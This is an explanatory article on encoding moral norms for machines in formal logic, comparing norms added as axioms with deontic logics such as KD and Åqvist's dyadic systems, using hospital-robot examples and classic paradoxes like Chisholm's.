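# Encoding norms for machines: axioms added to a logic or structure built into it

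## What does it take to write a moral norm in logic?

Machine ethics is the part of AI research that tries to make machines act within moral limits. In one approach, a designer uses formal logic to write norms and a description of the situation as formulas, and a program works out which actions the norms require, allow or rule out. The designer can either add the norms to an ordinary logic as extra premises or use a logic whose own vocabulary includes obligation and permission, so that some normative conclusions follow without a premise added specifically for them.

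In *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) argue for explicit norms by proposing a system that checks the actions suggested by any kind of AI planner before carrying them out. A separate ethical reasoner assesses each action against a written theory of the relevant ethics or law, then returns a verdict with an explanation. One of their examples is a smart home, which processes personal data around the clock and so has to comply with the EU's data protection rules. Because the norms and the reasoning steps are explicit, a person can read the reasons for a verdict and prove that it follows from the norms. Neither is straightforward when a neural network has picked up its norms in training. But a proof only shows that a verdict follows from the norms as written, so a badly written norm will still lead to bad verdicts.

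*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) builds on methods for turning broad principles into explicit, consistent rule sets, and *Formal Raising* (2026) lists earlier projects that applied formal ethical reasoning to loan-prediction software and an autonomous drone. Anyone who builds a system that follows moral norms must decide where to put the norms (among the premises or inside the logic), how they extend to cases nobody wrote down, and how to check that the machine complies with them.

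### Logics and the theories stated in them

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000), a logic typically consists of a language together with a deductive system, a semantics, or both.

The language determines which strings of symbols count as formulas. In first-order logic, the standard textbook system, a simple formula applies a predicate to one or more names, as in Student(ana). Longer formulas use ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or"), → ("if … then"), ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there is"). For example, ∀x (Student(x) → Enrolled(x)) means "every student is enrolled".

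The deductive system defines which steps in reasoning are legitimate. An axiom is a formula that a reasoner may write down without proof. A rule of inference allows a reasoner to derive a new formula from earlier ones. The most familiar rule is modus ponens, which derives B from A and A → B. A derivation is a finite list of formulas in which every line is a premise, an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines.

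The semantics defines truth relative to an interpretation, which specifies which objects exist, which object each name stands for and which objects each predicate holds of. An interpretation that makes every formula in a set true is a model of that set. A conclusion is a logical consequence of some premises when it is true in every model of them. This matches the idea in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* that the conclusion must be true, "in virtue of logic alone", if the premises are. An argument therefore fails if even one interpretation, called a countermodel, makes its premises true and its conclusion false. In first-order logic, a conclusion can be derived from premises exactly when it is a logical consequence of them.

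A set of formulas is consistent when it has at least one model, meaning an interpretation that makes all of them true. Every conclusion follows from an inconsistent set, because no interpretation makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. A program reasoning from an inconsistent set of norms can therefore prove that an action is obligatory and also that it is forbidden.

First-order logic fixes what "every" and "not" contribute to an argument but leaves the meaning of Student open. Anything the designer wants to hold of students has to go into a domain theory, the set of statements about a subject from which the designer uses the logic to draw conclusions. For example, a university's exam regulations, written as formulas, would be a domain theory. LogiKEy, a framework by Benzmüller and colleagues for building ethical reasoners, explicitly separates the logic from the domain theory.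 It has one layer for the logic, one for the ethical or legal domain theory and one for applications. Problems in an application can lead the designer to revise the theory or the logic itself.

Logical consequence is about truth, and many philosophers have held that a sentence like "you ought to keep your promises" cannot be true or false. Yet some norms do seem to follow from others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* calls this Jørgensen's dilemma and describes a common response, which separates a norm from a statement about norms. An official who says "You may park here for one hour" can thereby create a permission. A passer-by who says the same words reports an existing permission, and the report is true or false. The passer-by's reading seems to be enough for a machine, since the program only has to work out what a given body of norms requires, not whether those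 norms are good.

### "You must submit the assignment, so you may submit it"

Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, introduce the choice of logic with a short argument: you are obliged to submit the assignment, therefore you are permitted to submit it. Almost anyone would accept this argument, but its conclusion does not follow in first-order logic alone.

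To see why, let the name *submit* stand for the act of submitting the assignment, and use one predicate for obligation and another for permission. The premise becomes Obliged(you, submit) and the conclusion Permitted(you, submit). In an interpretation with just two objects, you and the act, Obliged can hold of that pair while Permitted holds of nothing. The premise is then true and the conclusion false, so the conclusion does not follow. This looks like a trick only because the predicates are English words, whose meanings play no part in the logic. If the predicates were named Q and R, no one would expect R(you, submit) to follow from Q(you, submit).

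One additional axiom closes the gap:

1. Obliged(you, submit) (premise)
2. ∀x ∀a (Obliged(x, a) → Permitted(x, a)) (added axiom)
3. Obliged(you, submit) → Permitted(you, submit) (line 2, applied to you and this act)
4. Permitted(you, submit) (lines 1 and 3, modus ponens)

Line 2 rules out the countermodel, because any interpretation in which Obliged holds of a pair and Permitted does not would make line 2 false. The designer writes line 2 only once, since it covers every agent and every act. But it is still a premise, so removing it makes the inference invalid and leaves first-order logic unchanged.

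### Obligation as truth in every acceptable world

Deontic logics start from a different language. Instead of a predicate that holds of agents and acts, they have an operator O that attaches to a whole formula, much as ¬ does. Let s be the sentence "you submit the assignment". Then Os reads "it is obligatory that you submit the assignment". Permission and prohibition need no symbols of their own, because O and ¬ suffice to define them:

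- PA means ¬O¬A: A is permitted when its negation is not obligatory.
- FA means O¬A: A is forbidden when its negation is obligatory.

The best-known system of this kind is KD, also called standard deontic logic, which grew out of work that the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, set it out compactly. It contains all of propositional logic (the part of logic that deals with ¬, ∧, ∨ and →), including modus ponens, and adds two axioms and a rule:

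- K: O(A → B) → (OA → OB). If a conditional is obligatory and so is its "if" part, then its "then" part is obligatory too.
- D: OA → PA. Whatever is obligatory is permitted.
- Necessitation: if A is a theorem, so is OA.

With D, the assignment argument takes three lines. Os is the premise, Os → Ps is an instance of D, and Ps follows by modus ponens. The designer adds only the duty itself to the domain theory.

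A sceptic will notice that D looks a good deal like the axiom that first-order logic needed. The semantics gives the better account of where the inference comes from. Logicians interpret O with possible worlds, complete ways that things might be. For each world, some worlds are acceptable from it, meaning that everything obligatory in the first world actually happens in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke-Style Semantics for SDL* defines the structure as a non-empty set W of worlds with a relation A between them, such that for every world i there is at least one world j with Aij. A valuation then fixes which simple sentences are true at which worlds, and the operators work as follows:

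- OB is true at world i when B is true at every world acceptable from i.
- PB is true at i when B is true at some world acceptable from i.

Suppose that in the actual world you never hand the assignment in, but you do in both of the worlds that are acceptable from it. Then Os is true in the actual world although s is false there. The logic should allow this, since people break their obligations. McNamara and Prakken report a view from computer science that deontic logic belongs in any system that has to reason about the difference between what ought to be the case and what is.

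The countermodel from the first-order version no longer works here. It would need a world i where Os is true and Ps is false. If Os is true at i, then s is true at every world acceptable from i. There is at least one such world, so s is true at some acceptable world, and Ps is therefore true at i. O and P are both evaluated over the same set of acceptable worlds, whereas Obliged and Permitted were separate predicates that an interpretation could assign independently.

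The argument did assume that every world has at least one world acceptable from it. Without that requirement, there could be a world from which no world is acceptable. Every obligation would be true there, because no acceptable world would violate it, and every permission would be false. A requirement like this on the relation between worlds is called a frame condition, and one can fairly ask whether it is just an axiom in another form.

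Given the definition of P, D also implies that A and ¬A are never both obligatory, which is more contentious than the assignment example suggests. It fits poorly with the passer-by's reading of norms, on which formulas describe what some rulebook requires, because real rulebooks sometimes contain conflicting requirements. McNamara and Prakken attribute to the philosopher Carlos Alchourrón, among others, the point that conflicting obligations may be inconsistent as norms, but one should be able to describe an inconsistent system of norms consistently. So a designer who picks KD, knowingly or not, takes a position on whether the logic should allow such descriptions.

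### What the software does

Programs can carry out such arguments. A theorem prover searches for a derivation or checks one that a person supplies. A model finder searches for an interpretation in which given formulas are true. It can look for a countermodel, which is an interpretation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. It can also test whether a set of norms is consistent by looking for an interpretation where all of them are true.

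Much of the work on norms uses Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant for higher-order logic, which can quantify over predicates and functions as well as objects. Its Sledgehammer tool sends problems to various automated provers, and its Nitpick tool finds models. Researchers add deontic logics through definitions. In Farjami and colleagues' version of KD, a formula is a function from worlds to truth values, and OA is true at a world w when A is true at every world related to w. They use Nitpick to confirm that the whole encoding is consistent.

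A failed search by a theorem prover or model finder is less informative than a successful one. The prover may have run out of time, and the model finder may have stopped before it reached a large enough model. No program can settle every question in higher-order logic, although Benzmüller and colleagues report that this was often not a problem in their case studies.

### The two encodings

The assignment example illustrates both methods. In an *axiomatic encoding*, the designer adds norms to the domain theory as premises and leaves the logic unchanged, as in line 2 of the first-order derivation. In a *built-in encoding*, normative inferences follow from the logic's own operators, rules and semantics, as they do in KD. Farjami and colleagues call these encodings "logic-external" and "logic-internal" respectively. They compared the two experimentally, using language models to write the formulas.

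A built-in encoding moves only the general connection between obligation and permission from the domain theory into the logic. Someone still has to write down the particular duties, whichever encoding they choose. The duty to submit the assignment, Os, was a premise in KD, just as Obliged(you, submit) was in first-order logic. Without premises, KD makes only logical truths obligatory, such as that you either submit the assignment or do not.

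The encodings also differ in how many connections between moral terms they build in. In KD, "forbidden" already excludes "permitted", because the definitions of F and P make FA and ¬PA equivalent. In first-order logic, Forbidden is one more predicate with no ties to the others, so the designer has to think of the axiom that forbidden acts are not permitted and add it. A designer who disagrees with that axiom can leave it out, whereas in KD the connection comes with the operators.

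## How are norms added as axioms?

An axiomatic encoding starts with a vocabulary. Suppose a hospital wants a program to judge whether a nursing robot, r2, may postpone a patient's pain relief. The designer picks predicates for the relevant facts, such as InPain(p) for "patient p is in pain" and Postpones(a, p) for "act a postpones p's pain relief". The moral words need predicates too: Forbidden(x, a) and Permitted(x, a) hold when agent x is forbidden, or permitted, to do a. The designer then writes general norms, adds the facts of the case and lets the program derive a verdict:

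1. ∀x ∀a ∀p (Postpones(a, p) ∧ InPain(p) → Forbidden(x, a)) (norm)
2. ∀x ∀a (Forbidden(x, a) → ¬Permitted(x, a)) (link between two moral words)
3. Postpones(wait, h2) (fact)
4. InPain(h2) (fact)
5. Forbidden(r2, wait) (lines 1, 3 and 4)
6. ¬Permitted(r2, wait) (lines 2 and 5)

The designer should also test the theory for consistency. Suppose the hospital's finance office adds a norm that any act which saves an expensive drug is permitted. A model finder will still find a model of the norms and the link in line 2, such as one where no act both postpones pain relief and saves a drug. But once the designer adds the fact that waiting saves an expensive drug, no model is left. So the test has to include the kinds of facts that the robot will encounter on the ward. It also has to include line 2, because without it Forbidden and Permitted could both hold of the same act, and the model finder would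 not detect the conflict.

### A proof before every act

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, turned this procedure into a general method for controlling robots. Human overseers first select an ethical code. They may blend theories, for example by using utilitarian rules for the dosage of painkillers and strict duties for mercy killing. Someone then formalises the code in a deontic logic and adds two sets of formulas with no ethical content. One set states general truths, such as that "later than" is a transitive relation, and the other describes the workplace, including details such as the hospital's floor plan. The robot may perform an action only if a prover can derive from the code and these formulas that the action is permissible. Bringsjord (2006), in *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the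 Rescue!*, adds that every such proof must be translatable into smooth English.

Requiring a proof of permission is stricter than letting the robot do anything its code does not forbid. In KD, a code whose only duty is Os entails Ps. But for an unrelated, harmless act h, it entails neither Ph nor ¬Ph, because some models of the code have an acceptable world where h happens and others do not. A robot that needs a proof of permission would therefore not do h. This helps explain why Bringsjord and colleagues want a hospital's code to classify each relevant procedure as permissible, forbidden or obligatory.

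If the prover cannot reach a verdict, the robot suspends its behaviour and consults its overseers. They reason about the case using an interactive system that lets them call on theorem provers and model finders. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore favour natural deduction, a style of proof in which the reasoner makes suppositions and later discharges them, much as mathematicians do. Many automated provers instead use resolution, a method whose output most people cannot follow.

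They prefer proof to testing because a robot can pass every trial and still misbehave in the next situation, whereas a proof covers every situation in which its premises hold. That advantage depends on the premises being true of the actual robot and ward.

### Two robots in intensive care

Their worked example is set in an imagined intensive care unit in 2020. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support and should gradually come off it as her strength returns. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain that only a very costly drug controls. R1 could end H1's life support without human authorisation, to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists. This action is *term* in the formulas. R2 could delay H2's medication to save the hospital money, and this action is *delay*.

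The codes use two operators from a logic of agency by the philosopher John Horty. "Ought₁ A" means that R1 ought to see to it that A, and "Does₁ A" means that R1 does see to it that A. A subscript 2 refers to R2. (The obligation operator is spelled out because O is also the name of a code.) Four codes are candidates:

- J → Ought₁ term. Under this harsh utilitarian code, R1 ought to end life support.
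- J* → J ∧ Ought₂ delay. This code includes J and extends the harshness to R2.
- O → Ought₂ ¬delay. Under this common-sense code, R2 ought not to delay the medication.
- O* → O ∧ Ought₁ ¬term. This code includes O and also protects H1's life support.

Four more formulas rank the outcomes, from (+!!) as the best through (−) and (−!) to (−!!) as the worst. The best outcome, for example, has the formula Does₁ ¬term ∧ Does₂ ¬delay → (+!!). If the robots do whatever their code requires, the codes lead to these results:

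| Code in force | What the robots do | Outcome | Does (+!!) follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ends life support; R2's conduct is open | (−!) if R2 treats the pain on time, (−!!) if it delays | No |
| J* | R1 ends life support; R2 delays | (−!!) | No |
| O | R2 treats the pain on time; R1's conduct is open | (+!!) if R1 keeps life support on, (−!) if it ends it | No |
| O* | R1 keeps life support on; R2 treats the pain on time | (+!!) | Yes |

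Bringsjord and colleagues put only the question in the last column to their prover. The proof for O* needs an assumption that connects what robots ought to do with what they do. They assume that the robots meet all "stringent" obligations: if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that A, then it does see to it that A. With the obligations in the codes taken as stringent, the proof is short:

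1. O* (supposition)
2. O ∧ Ought₁ ¬term (line 1 and the formula for O*)
3. Ought₂ ¬delay (line 2 and the formula for O)
4. Does₁ ¬term (line 2, obligation met)
5. Does₂ ¬delay (line 3, obligation met)
6. (+!!) (lines 4 and 5 and the ranking of outcomes)

The codes contain only single Oughts, so someone still has to justify treating them as stringent. Bringsjord and colleagues leave that justification to human oversight and the interactive system.

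Code O fails because it contains nothing about life support. In a countermodel, R2 delivers the medication on time while R1 switches off the life support, yet every formula in the theory is true.

The result is fairly modest. The designers attached the label (+!!) to the combination in which neither harmful act happens, and O* tells both robots to avoid those acts, so the answer was almost certain from the start. The example is useful mainly because it shows a machine carrying out each step. The ranking of outcomes also reflects a moral judgment. If the designers had attached (+!!) to the combination in which R1 harvests the organs and R2 saves the money, J* would have passed the same test. *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel* (Murakami 2007) describes the system as picking the code that produces a desirable outcome, but people had already decided which outcome was desirable.

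### The logic underneath the codes

This encoding is axiomatic because the codes are added as extra premises, but the underlying logic already has normative structure. Horty's logic ties obligations to the values of the outcomes that an agent's choices can lead to, and Murakami worked out axioms for it. According to *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020), the implementation encodes Murakami's system in the proof tool Athena.

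Murakami gives the "sees to it" operators the axioms of the modal logic S5, which include the principle that whatever an agent sees to is the case. The obligation operators are "normal", so they obey counterparts of KD's K axiom and necessitation rule. Further axioms connect the operators, and one set of them makes agents independent, meaning that any combination of their choices can occur together. She proves that the system is complete and that it is decidable, so a program can in principle determine whether any formula is a theorem.

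The word "axiom" covers two different things in the hospital case. Murakami's axioms fix how obligation and agency work for any agent, while J → Ought₁ term is a premise about one robot on one ward. This case, the best-known example of an axiomatic encoding, is therefore a mixture, with a particular code stated as premises and the general behaviour of Ought and Does built into the logic.

The proof for O* makes little use of the built-in part, since most of its steps are modus ponens. The built-in part would matter more if overseers put J* and O* in force together. R2 would then see to it that the medication is delayed and also that it is not delayed. Since whatever R2 sees to is the case, a contradiction would follow without anyone having to write an extra axiom.

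Bringsjord and colleagues also sketch a version for ordinary first-order provers. It turns the deontic operators and words like "not" into functions that build terms standing for formulas, and a predicate T marks the formulas that are theorems. The protection of H1 in O* becomes O* → T(o(r1, n(term))), where o stands for "ought" and n for "not". The prover treats o as an arbitrary function symbol, so any principle about obligation that a proof needs must also be added as an axiom.

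### Handing the case to an automated prover

Eight years later, *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2014) redid the hospital case in KD and gave it to a fully automatic prover. KD has no operators for agents, so "R1 ends life support" becomes a simple sentence. That loses little here, since each robot has only one act to perform or avoid. The paper also required the ranking of outcomes to hold in every acceptable world, because the obligations concern what happens in those worlds.

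To find out whether O* guarantees the best outcome, they looked for a contradiction among the codes, the ranking and two more statements: that O* is in force, and that (+!!) is false in some acceptable world. If no model makes all of these true, O* guarantees (+!!) in every acceptable world.

They translated the KD formulas into ALC, a description logic (a logic for defining concepts and the relations between them). Acceptability between worlds becomes a relation r, and "it is obligatory that A" becomes "everything r-related to this falls under A". The frame condition that every world has an acceptable world becomes a one-line statement that everything is r-related to something. They then translated the result into if-then clauses for Hyper, an existing theorem prover, instead of writing a new prover for KD.

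Hyper confirmed that the combination for O* has no model. Further tests showed that J, J* and O do not guarantee the best outcome. Hyper is a decision procedure for description logics of this kind, so given enough time it always reaches a correct yes or no. Its negative results for J, J* and O are therefore as reliable as its positive result for O*, unlike a failed search in higher-order logic. The test for O* took 0.048 seconds, or 2.596 seconds including the translation into clauses. Pellet, a reasoner made for description logics, took 2.548 seconds on the same problem.

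The two versions prove slightly different things. Furbach and colleagues dropped the assumption that robots meet their obligations, so Hyper proved only that (+!!) is true in every acceptable world, meaning that the best outcome ought to come about. They describe this result as showing that the best outcome "will come to pass", but R1 could still switch off the life support in the actual world without contradicting any of the formulas.

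Furbach and colleagues also use Hyper to maintain a set of norms. It can test whether the norms are consistent and whether a proposed norm adds anything to them. For the second test, they add the negation of the proposed norm to the existing norms. If the result has no model, the existing norms already imply the proposed one.

### What the designer gains and pays

Because every norm is a separate formula, an overseer can read, challenge and change it without changing the others. O and O* differ by one added obligation, which changes the prover's answer from no to yes. A proof also shows which norms a verdict depends on. If a relative asks why R2 did not hold back the expensive drug, an overseer can point to line 3 of the derivation, which cites code O. Dyoub and colleagues think that trust in an autonomous system is justified only if it behaves correctly and can explain its decisions in terms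 people can follow. Explicit formulas also make mistakes easier to spot. In the hospital paper's English paraphrase of J*, R1 delays H2's medication, but the formula assigns this to R2, the robot that looks after H2.

The drawback is that someone has to write everything down. The hospital example has only two acts, and even there code O left out life support. Bringsjord and colleagues say a realistic code would classify every basic action open to the hospital's robots. They expected the code, the general truths and the facts about the workplace to come to no more than four million formulas, and thought provers could handle that many. That doesn't show that a hospital could write and maintain them.

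A designer who starts from a logic with no deontic structure also has to write axioms that link moral words to one another. Adding "optional" to a first-order theory, for example, means stating that optional acts are neither obligatory nor forbidden. Each further word needs something similar, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists many that deontic logicians study, including "omissible" (not obligatory), "beyond the call of duty", "claim", "liberty", "power" and "immunity".

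Missing links between concepts such as obligation and permission are easy to overlook, because the only symptom is that the prover fails to find some proofs. Suppose a first-order theory contains Obliged(r2, treat) but no axiom that obligatory acts are permitted. If, as a safety measure, the robot acts only when it can prove that an act is permitted, it will find no such proof for treating H2, so the patient will stay in pain until a human steps in.

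### Can anyone list the norms in advance?

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, objects that such approaches assume "we humans can enumerate our moral intuition" before the machine handles any cases. His example is a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient. Given the axiom that harmful acts are forbidden and the fact that cutting causes harm, a prover will derive that the operation is forbidden. The designer can add an exception for treatment the patient has consented to, but the rule will need another for an unconscious accident victim, who cannot consent. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, had already criticised systems built on intuitions, partly because intuitions conflict.

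A hospital can start from its published code rather than from anyone's intuitions. The code is already a list of rules that staff have used and argued over, which the designer then translates. Bringsjord and colleagues describe something similar when they write that a code can include rules developed by ethicists who work on a particular application. Their method does not need a complete list, because the robot stops and asks when its code yields no verdict.

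This reply works well against the worry about gaps, but less well against the surgeon example. There the code does yield a verdict, but the wrong one, so the robot has no reason to ask anyone. Published codes are prone to this problem because they are written for professionals, who know without being told that a ban on harming patients does not cover surgery. Whoever formalises the code has to supply that unwritten knowledge. Olson replaces the list with one general principle, but concedes that people may still need moral intuition to describe an act properly before applying the principle.

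So the objection does not rule out axiomatic encoding for a machine with a narrow job and a well-developed code, though translating the code takes moral judgement as well as logical skill. The reply does not apply to jobs with no such code. Bringsjord and colleagues call their own approach "impotent" where people cannot formulate a code, and they advise against deploying robots in life-or-death situations unless ethicists and computer scientists can express the governing principles in plain language.

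## Which inferences do deontic logics build in?

A deontic logic builds in many links between moral words, including some that few designers would choose. In KD, axiom K lets us infer OB from O(A → B) and OA, axiom D lets us infer PA from OA, and necessitation makes every theorem obligatory. PA stands for ¬O¬A, so O and P are duals and OA is equivalent to ¬P¬A. Necessitation applies only to theorems, which are formulas provable without premises. "The patient is in pain" is a premise about one ward, so necessitation doesn't make her pain obligatory.

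The most important consequence of these principles is closure: if A is obligatory and B follows logically from A, then B is obligatory too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a short proof:

1. A → B (a theorem)
2. O(A → B) (line 1, necessitation)
3. O(A → B) → (OA → OB) (K)
4. OA → OB (lines 2 and 3, modus ponens)

Closure is often useful. If a nursing robot ought to give a drug and record the dose, closure yields the separate duty to give the drug, because "A and B" logically implies A.

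Separate duties also combine into one. Suppose OA and OB both hold. Since A → (B → (A ∧ B)) is a tautology, O(B → (A ∧ B)) follows from OA by closure. O(A ∧ B) then follows from this and OB by K.

KD also gives every act A one of three statuses: A is obligatory, A is forbidden, or A and ¬A are both permitted. The written norms may not settle which status an act has, but KD implies that it has one. This rules out a possibility that von Wright raised in 1968, that a rulebook might not mention an act at all, so that nobody has commanded, forbidden or permitted it.

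### Mail the letter or burn it

In 1941 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross described an odd inference that closure makes valid. Let m be "you mail the letter" and b be "you burn the letter":

1. Om (premise)
2. m → (m ∨ b) (tautology)
3. Om → O(m ∨ b) (line 2, closure)
4. O(m ∨ b) (lines 1 and 3, modus ponens)

The conclusion sounds wrong, since you could comply with it by burning the letter. A defender of KD can reply that line 4 is weak but harmless, because it does not permit burning and anyone who burns the letter still violates line 1. If the theory also contains O(m → ¬b), since a letter in the post is not in the fire, K yields O¬b, which forbids burning. On this view, the inference is dangerous only for a program that treats line 4 alone as a complete instruction.

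*Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) develops a logic in which Om does not imply O(m ∨ b). The formulas m and m ∧ (m ∨ b) are logically equivalent, so if a logic lets us swap equivalent formulas inside O, Om gives O(m ∧ (m ∨ b)). Splitting that duty into its parts then gives O(m ∨ b). A logic that avoids Ross's result must therefore restrict either the swap or the splitting, and both restrictions have drawbacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the swap perhaps the least controversial rule in deontic logic, and the nursing robot needed the splitting to find its duty to give the drug.

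Closure causes more trouble when a duty responds to something bad. In Arthur Prior's 1958 example, Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed. If we write this as O(h ∧ r), where h is "Jones helps Smith" and r is "someone robbed Smith", closure gives O(r), which says that the robbery ought to have happened. A defender of closure can reply that the correct translation is r → O(h), because the robbery is the condition of the duty, not part of its content.

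James Forrester's 1984 example shows that this move doesn't always work. In it, Doe ought not to kill his mother (O¬k), but if he does kill her, he ought to kill her gently (k → Og). He does kill her, so Og follows. Killing her gently entails killing her, so closure gives Ok, which D makes incompatible with O¬k.

### Chisholm's puzzle

Forrester's example involves a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies because someone has violated another obligation. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm had shown in 1963 that such obligations create problems for KD even without closure. In his example, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. In fact, he doesn't go.

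These four statements seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. With g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming", the most natural translation into KD leads to a contradiction:

1. Og (premise)
2. O(g → t) (premise)
3. ¬g → O¬t (premise)
4. ¬g (premise)
5. Og → Ot (line 2 and K)
6. Ot (lines 1 and 5)
7. O¬t (lines 3 and 4)
8. ¬O¬t (line 6, D and the definition of P)

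By lines 6 and 7, Jones ought to tell his neighbours and ought not to tell them, and line 8 is the negation of line 7. Removing D would stop the derivation at line 7, but this would hardly help, because lines 6 and 7 would combine into O(t ∧ ¬t). Since everything follows from a contradiction, closure would then make everything obligatory.

Other translations make one of the statements redundant. If we write the duty not to tell as O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from Og by closure, because g → (¬g → ¬t) is a tautology. If we write the duty to tell as g → Ot, it follows from ¬g, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports nearly universal agreement that KD cannot faithfully express duties like Jones's duty not to tell. KD's defenders therefore lack a reply as good as the one they gave to Ross. They can still use KD where no norm depends on a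 violation, as in the hospital codes.

Benzmüller and colleagues found Chisholm's pattern in EU data protection law. A company must process personal data lawfully, and if it processes data unlawfully, it must erase them. An agreement with a customer can add a duty to keep data that the company processes lawfully. The researchers encoded these norms in KD, together with the fact that someone had processed a man's data unlawfully. The model finder found no model, and a prover derived a contradiction within milliseconds. The prover also confirmed that the theory implied an obligation to kill Mary, a woman unrelated to the case.

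### Two ways to detach a duty

Chisholm's contradiction relies on two ways of getting an unconditional duty from a conditional one:

- *Factual detachment*: if B is obligatory given A, and A is true, then B is obligatory.
- *Deontic detachment*: if B is obligatory given A, and A is obligatory, then B is obligatory.

Factual detachment implies that Jones ought not to say he is coming, because he isn't going. Deontic detachment implies that he ought to say it, because he ought to be going. KD allows both, depending on how the designer writes the conditional. Modus ponens gives factual detachment from A → OB, and axiom K gives deontic detachment from O(A → B). A repair has to block one of them or separate their conclusions so that they don't conflict.

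### Ranking the worlds

KD divides worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so it can't represent one violation as worse than another. In 1969 Bengt Hansson analysed conditional duties by ranking worlds from better to worse, and Lennart Åqvist later developed this idea into a family of modal logics. *Dyadic Obligations* (Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent, 2024) studies the weakest of these logics, system E.

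E has a conditional operator, O(A|B), which is read "given B, A is obligatory". A best B-world is a world where B is true and for which B is true in no better world. O(A|B) holds when A is true in every best B-world. An unconditional duty, OA, is short for O(A|⊤), where ⊤ is any tautology, so OA holds when A is true in all the best worlds overall.

Chisholm's statements become O(g|⊤), O(t|g), O(¬t|¬g) and ¬g. A ranking of four worlds makes them all true:

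| Rank | What Jones does |
|---|---|
| 1 (best) | Goes and tells his neighbours he is coming |
| 2 | Goes without telling them |
| 3 | Stays at home and does not tell them he is coming |
| 4 (worst) | Stays at home after telling them he is coming |

He goes in the best world overall, and in the best world where he goes, he tells them. In the best world where he stays at home, he doesn't tell them. If the actual world is at rank 3 or 4, he doesn't go, so all four statements are true.

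They are also independent. Swapping ranks 3 and 4, for example, falsifies only the duty not to tell, while swapping ranks 1 and 2 falsifies only the duty to tell. Ciabattoni and colleagues treat Forrester's paradox of the gentle murder in the same way. Their proof procedure produces a model with two worlds, in which the world without a killing ranks above the world with a gentle killing.

E allows deontic detachment. Suppose Jones goes in all the best worlds. No world is better than any of these, so they are also among the best worlds where he goes. By O(t|g), he tells his neighbours in them, so Ot holds. Factual detachment fails in the same ranking. Jones stays at home and O(¬t|¬g) is true, but O¬t is false because he tells his neighbours in the best world overall.

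Suppose the nursing robot R2 ought to give a painkiller at noon. If it gives the painkiller, it ought to record the dose, and if it doesn't, it ought not to record one. At noon the drug cabinet is empty. The unconditional duty to record a dose still follows in E, so a robot that acted on its unconditional duties would record a dose in the patient's chart that it hadn't given.

The program should instead compute what is obligatory given the facts, and E then gives the right answer about the chart. But E also has the axiom O(A|A), since A is true in all the best A-worlds. So in E, withholding the painkiller is obligatory given that R2 withholds it. A designer therefore can't read every formula of the form O(A|B) as advice. Ciabattoni and colleagues note that logicians have long debated whether this axiom is reasonable.

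Ross's inference also survives. If you mail the letter in all the best worlds, you mail it or burn it in all of them.

E even lacks one of KD's more welcome inferences. Because E puts no requirements on the ranking, two worlds can each be better than the other. If these are the only worlds, there is no best world, and every statement is obligatory because no best world makes it false. Os is then true and Ps is false, so "you must submit the assignment, so you may submit it" is not valid in E. Rozplokhas (2024), in *LEGO-like Small Model Constructions for Åqvist's Logics*, sets out the requirements that produce the stronger systems:

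| Logic | Requirement on the ranking | Example of an inference it allows |
|---|---|---|
| E | None | Deontic detachment |
| F | If B is true in some world, there is a best B-world | Whatever is obligatory given a possible condition is also permitted given it |
| F+(CM) | Every B-world is a best B-world or worse than one, and "at least as good as" is transitive | Fulfilling one duty leaves the other duties in the same situation unchanged |
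| G | The requirements of F+(CM), and any two worlds are comparable | Adding a permitted circumstance leaves existing duties unchanged |

Jones's ranking meets all of these requirements, so Chisholm's statements are consistent in all four logics. A designer who wants the assignment inference needs at least F. Someone who thinks some moral options, such as two very different careers, are not comparable has a reason to avoid G.

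### Ideal and actual duties

José Carmo and Andrew Jones keep both kinds of detachment but assign their conclusions to different operators. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent, 2018) describes the logic and makes it usable in existing provers. Each world has a set of potential alternatives, roughly what could have happened. Some or all of these are also actual alternatives, roughly what is still open. A function called *ob* specifies which statements are obligatory in each context, where a context is a set of worlds.

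A statement is an ideal duty (Carmo and Jones call it "primary") if it is obligatory in the context of the potential alternatives and false in at least one of them. It is an actual duty if it passes the same test for the actual alternatives. In plain language, *ob* obeys five rules:

1. A contradiction is never obligatory.
2. Only the worlds in a context matter to what is obligatory there.
3. Obligatory statements combine if they can all be true together in the context.
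4. A duty in a narrow context becomes a conditional duty in a wider one: either the narrow context does not apply, or the duty is met.
5. A duty in a wide context remains in any narrower context where it can still be met.

Suppose it is settled that Jones will stay at home, but he could still phone his neighbours. All four worlds in his ranking are potential alternatives, while only the two where he stays at home are actual alternatives. Not telling is obligatory in the context of staying at home, and he could still tell them, so not telling is an actual duty. Going is an ideal duty. By rule 4, the duty to tell if he goes becomes a duty in the full context, and rule 3 combines it with the duty to go. So ideally Jones goes and tells his neighbours, but as things stand he ought not to tell them. The logic uses different operators for these conclusions, so they don't contradict each other.

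Requiring a duty to be false in some alternative also avoids E's odd result about R2. Jones has no actual duty to stay at home, because he stays at home in every alternative still open to him.

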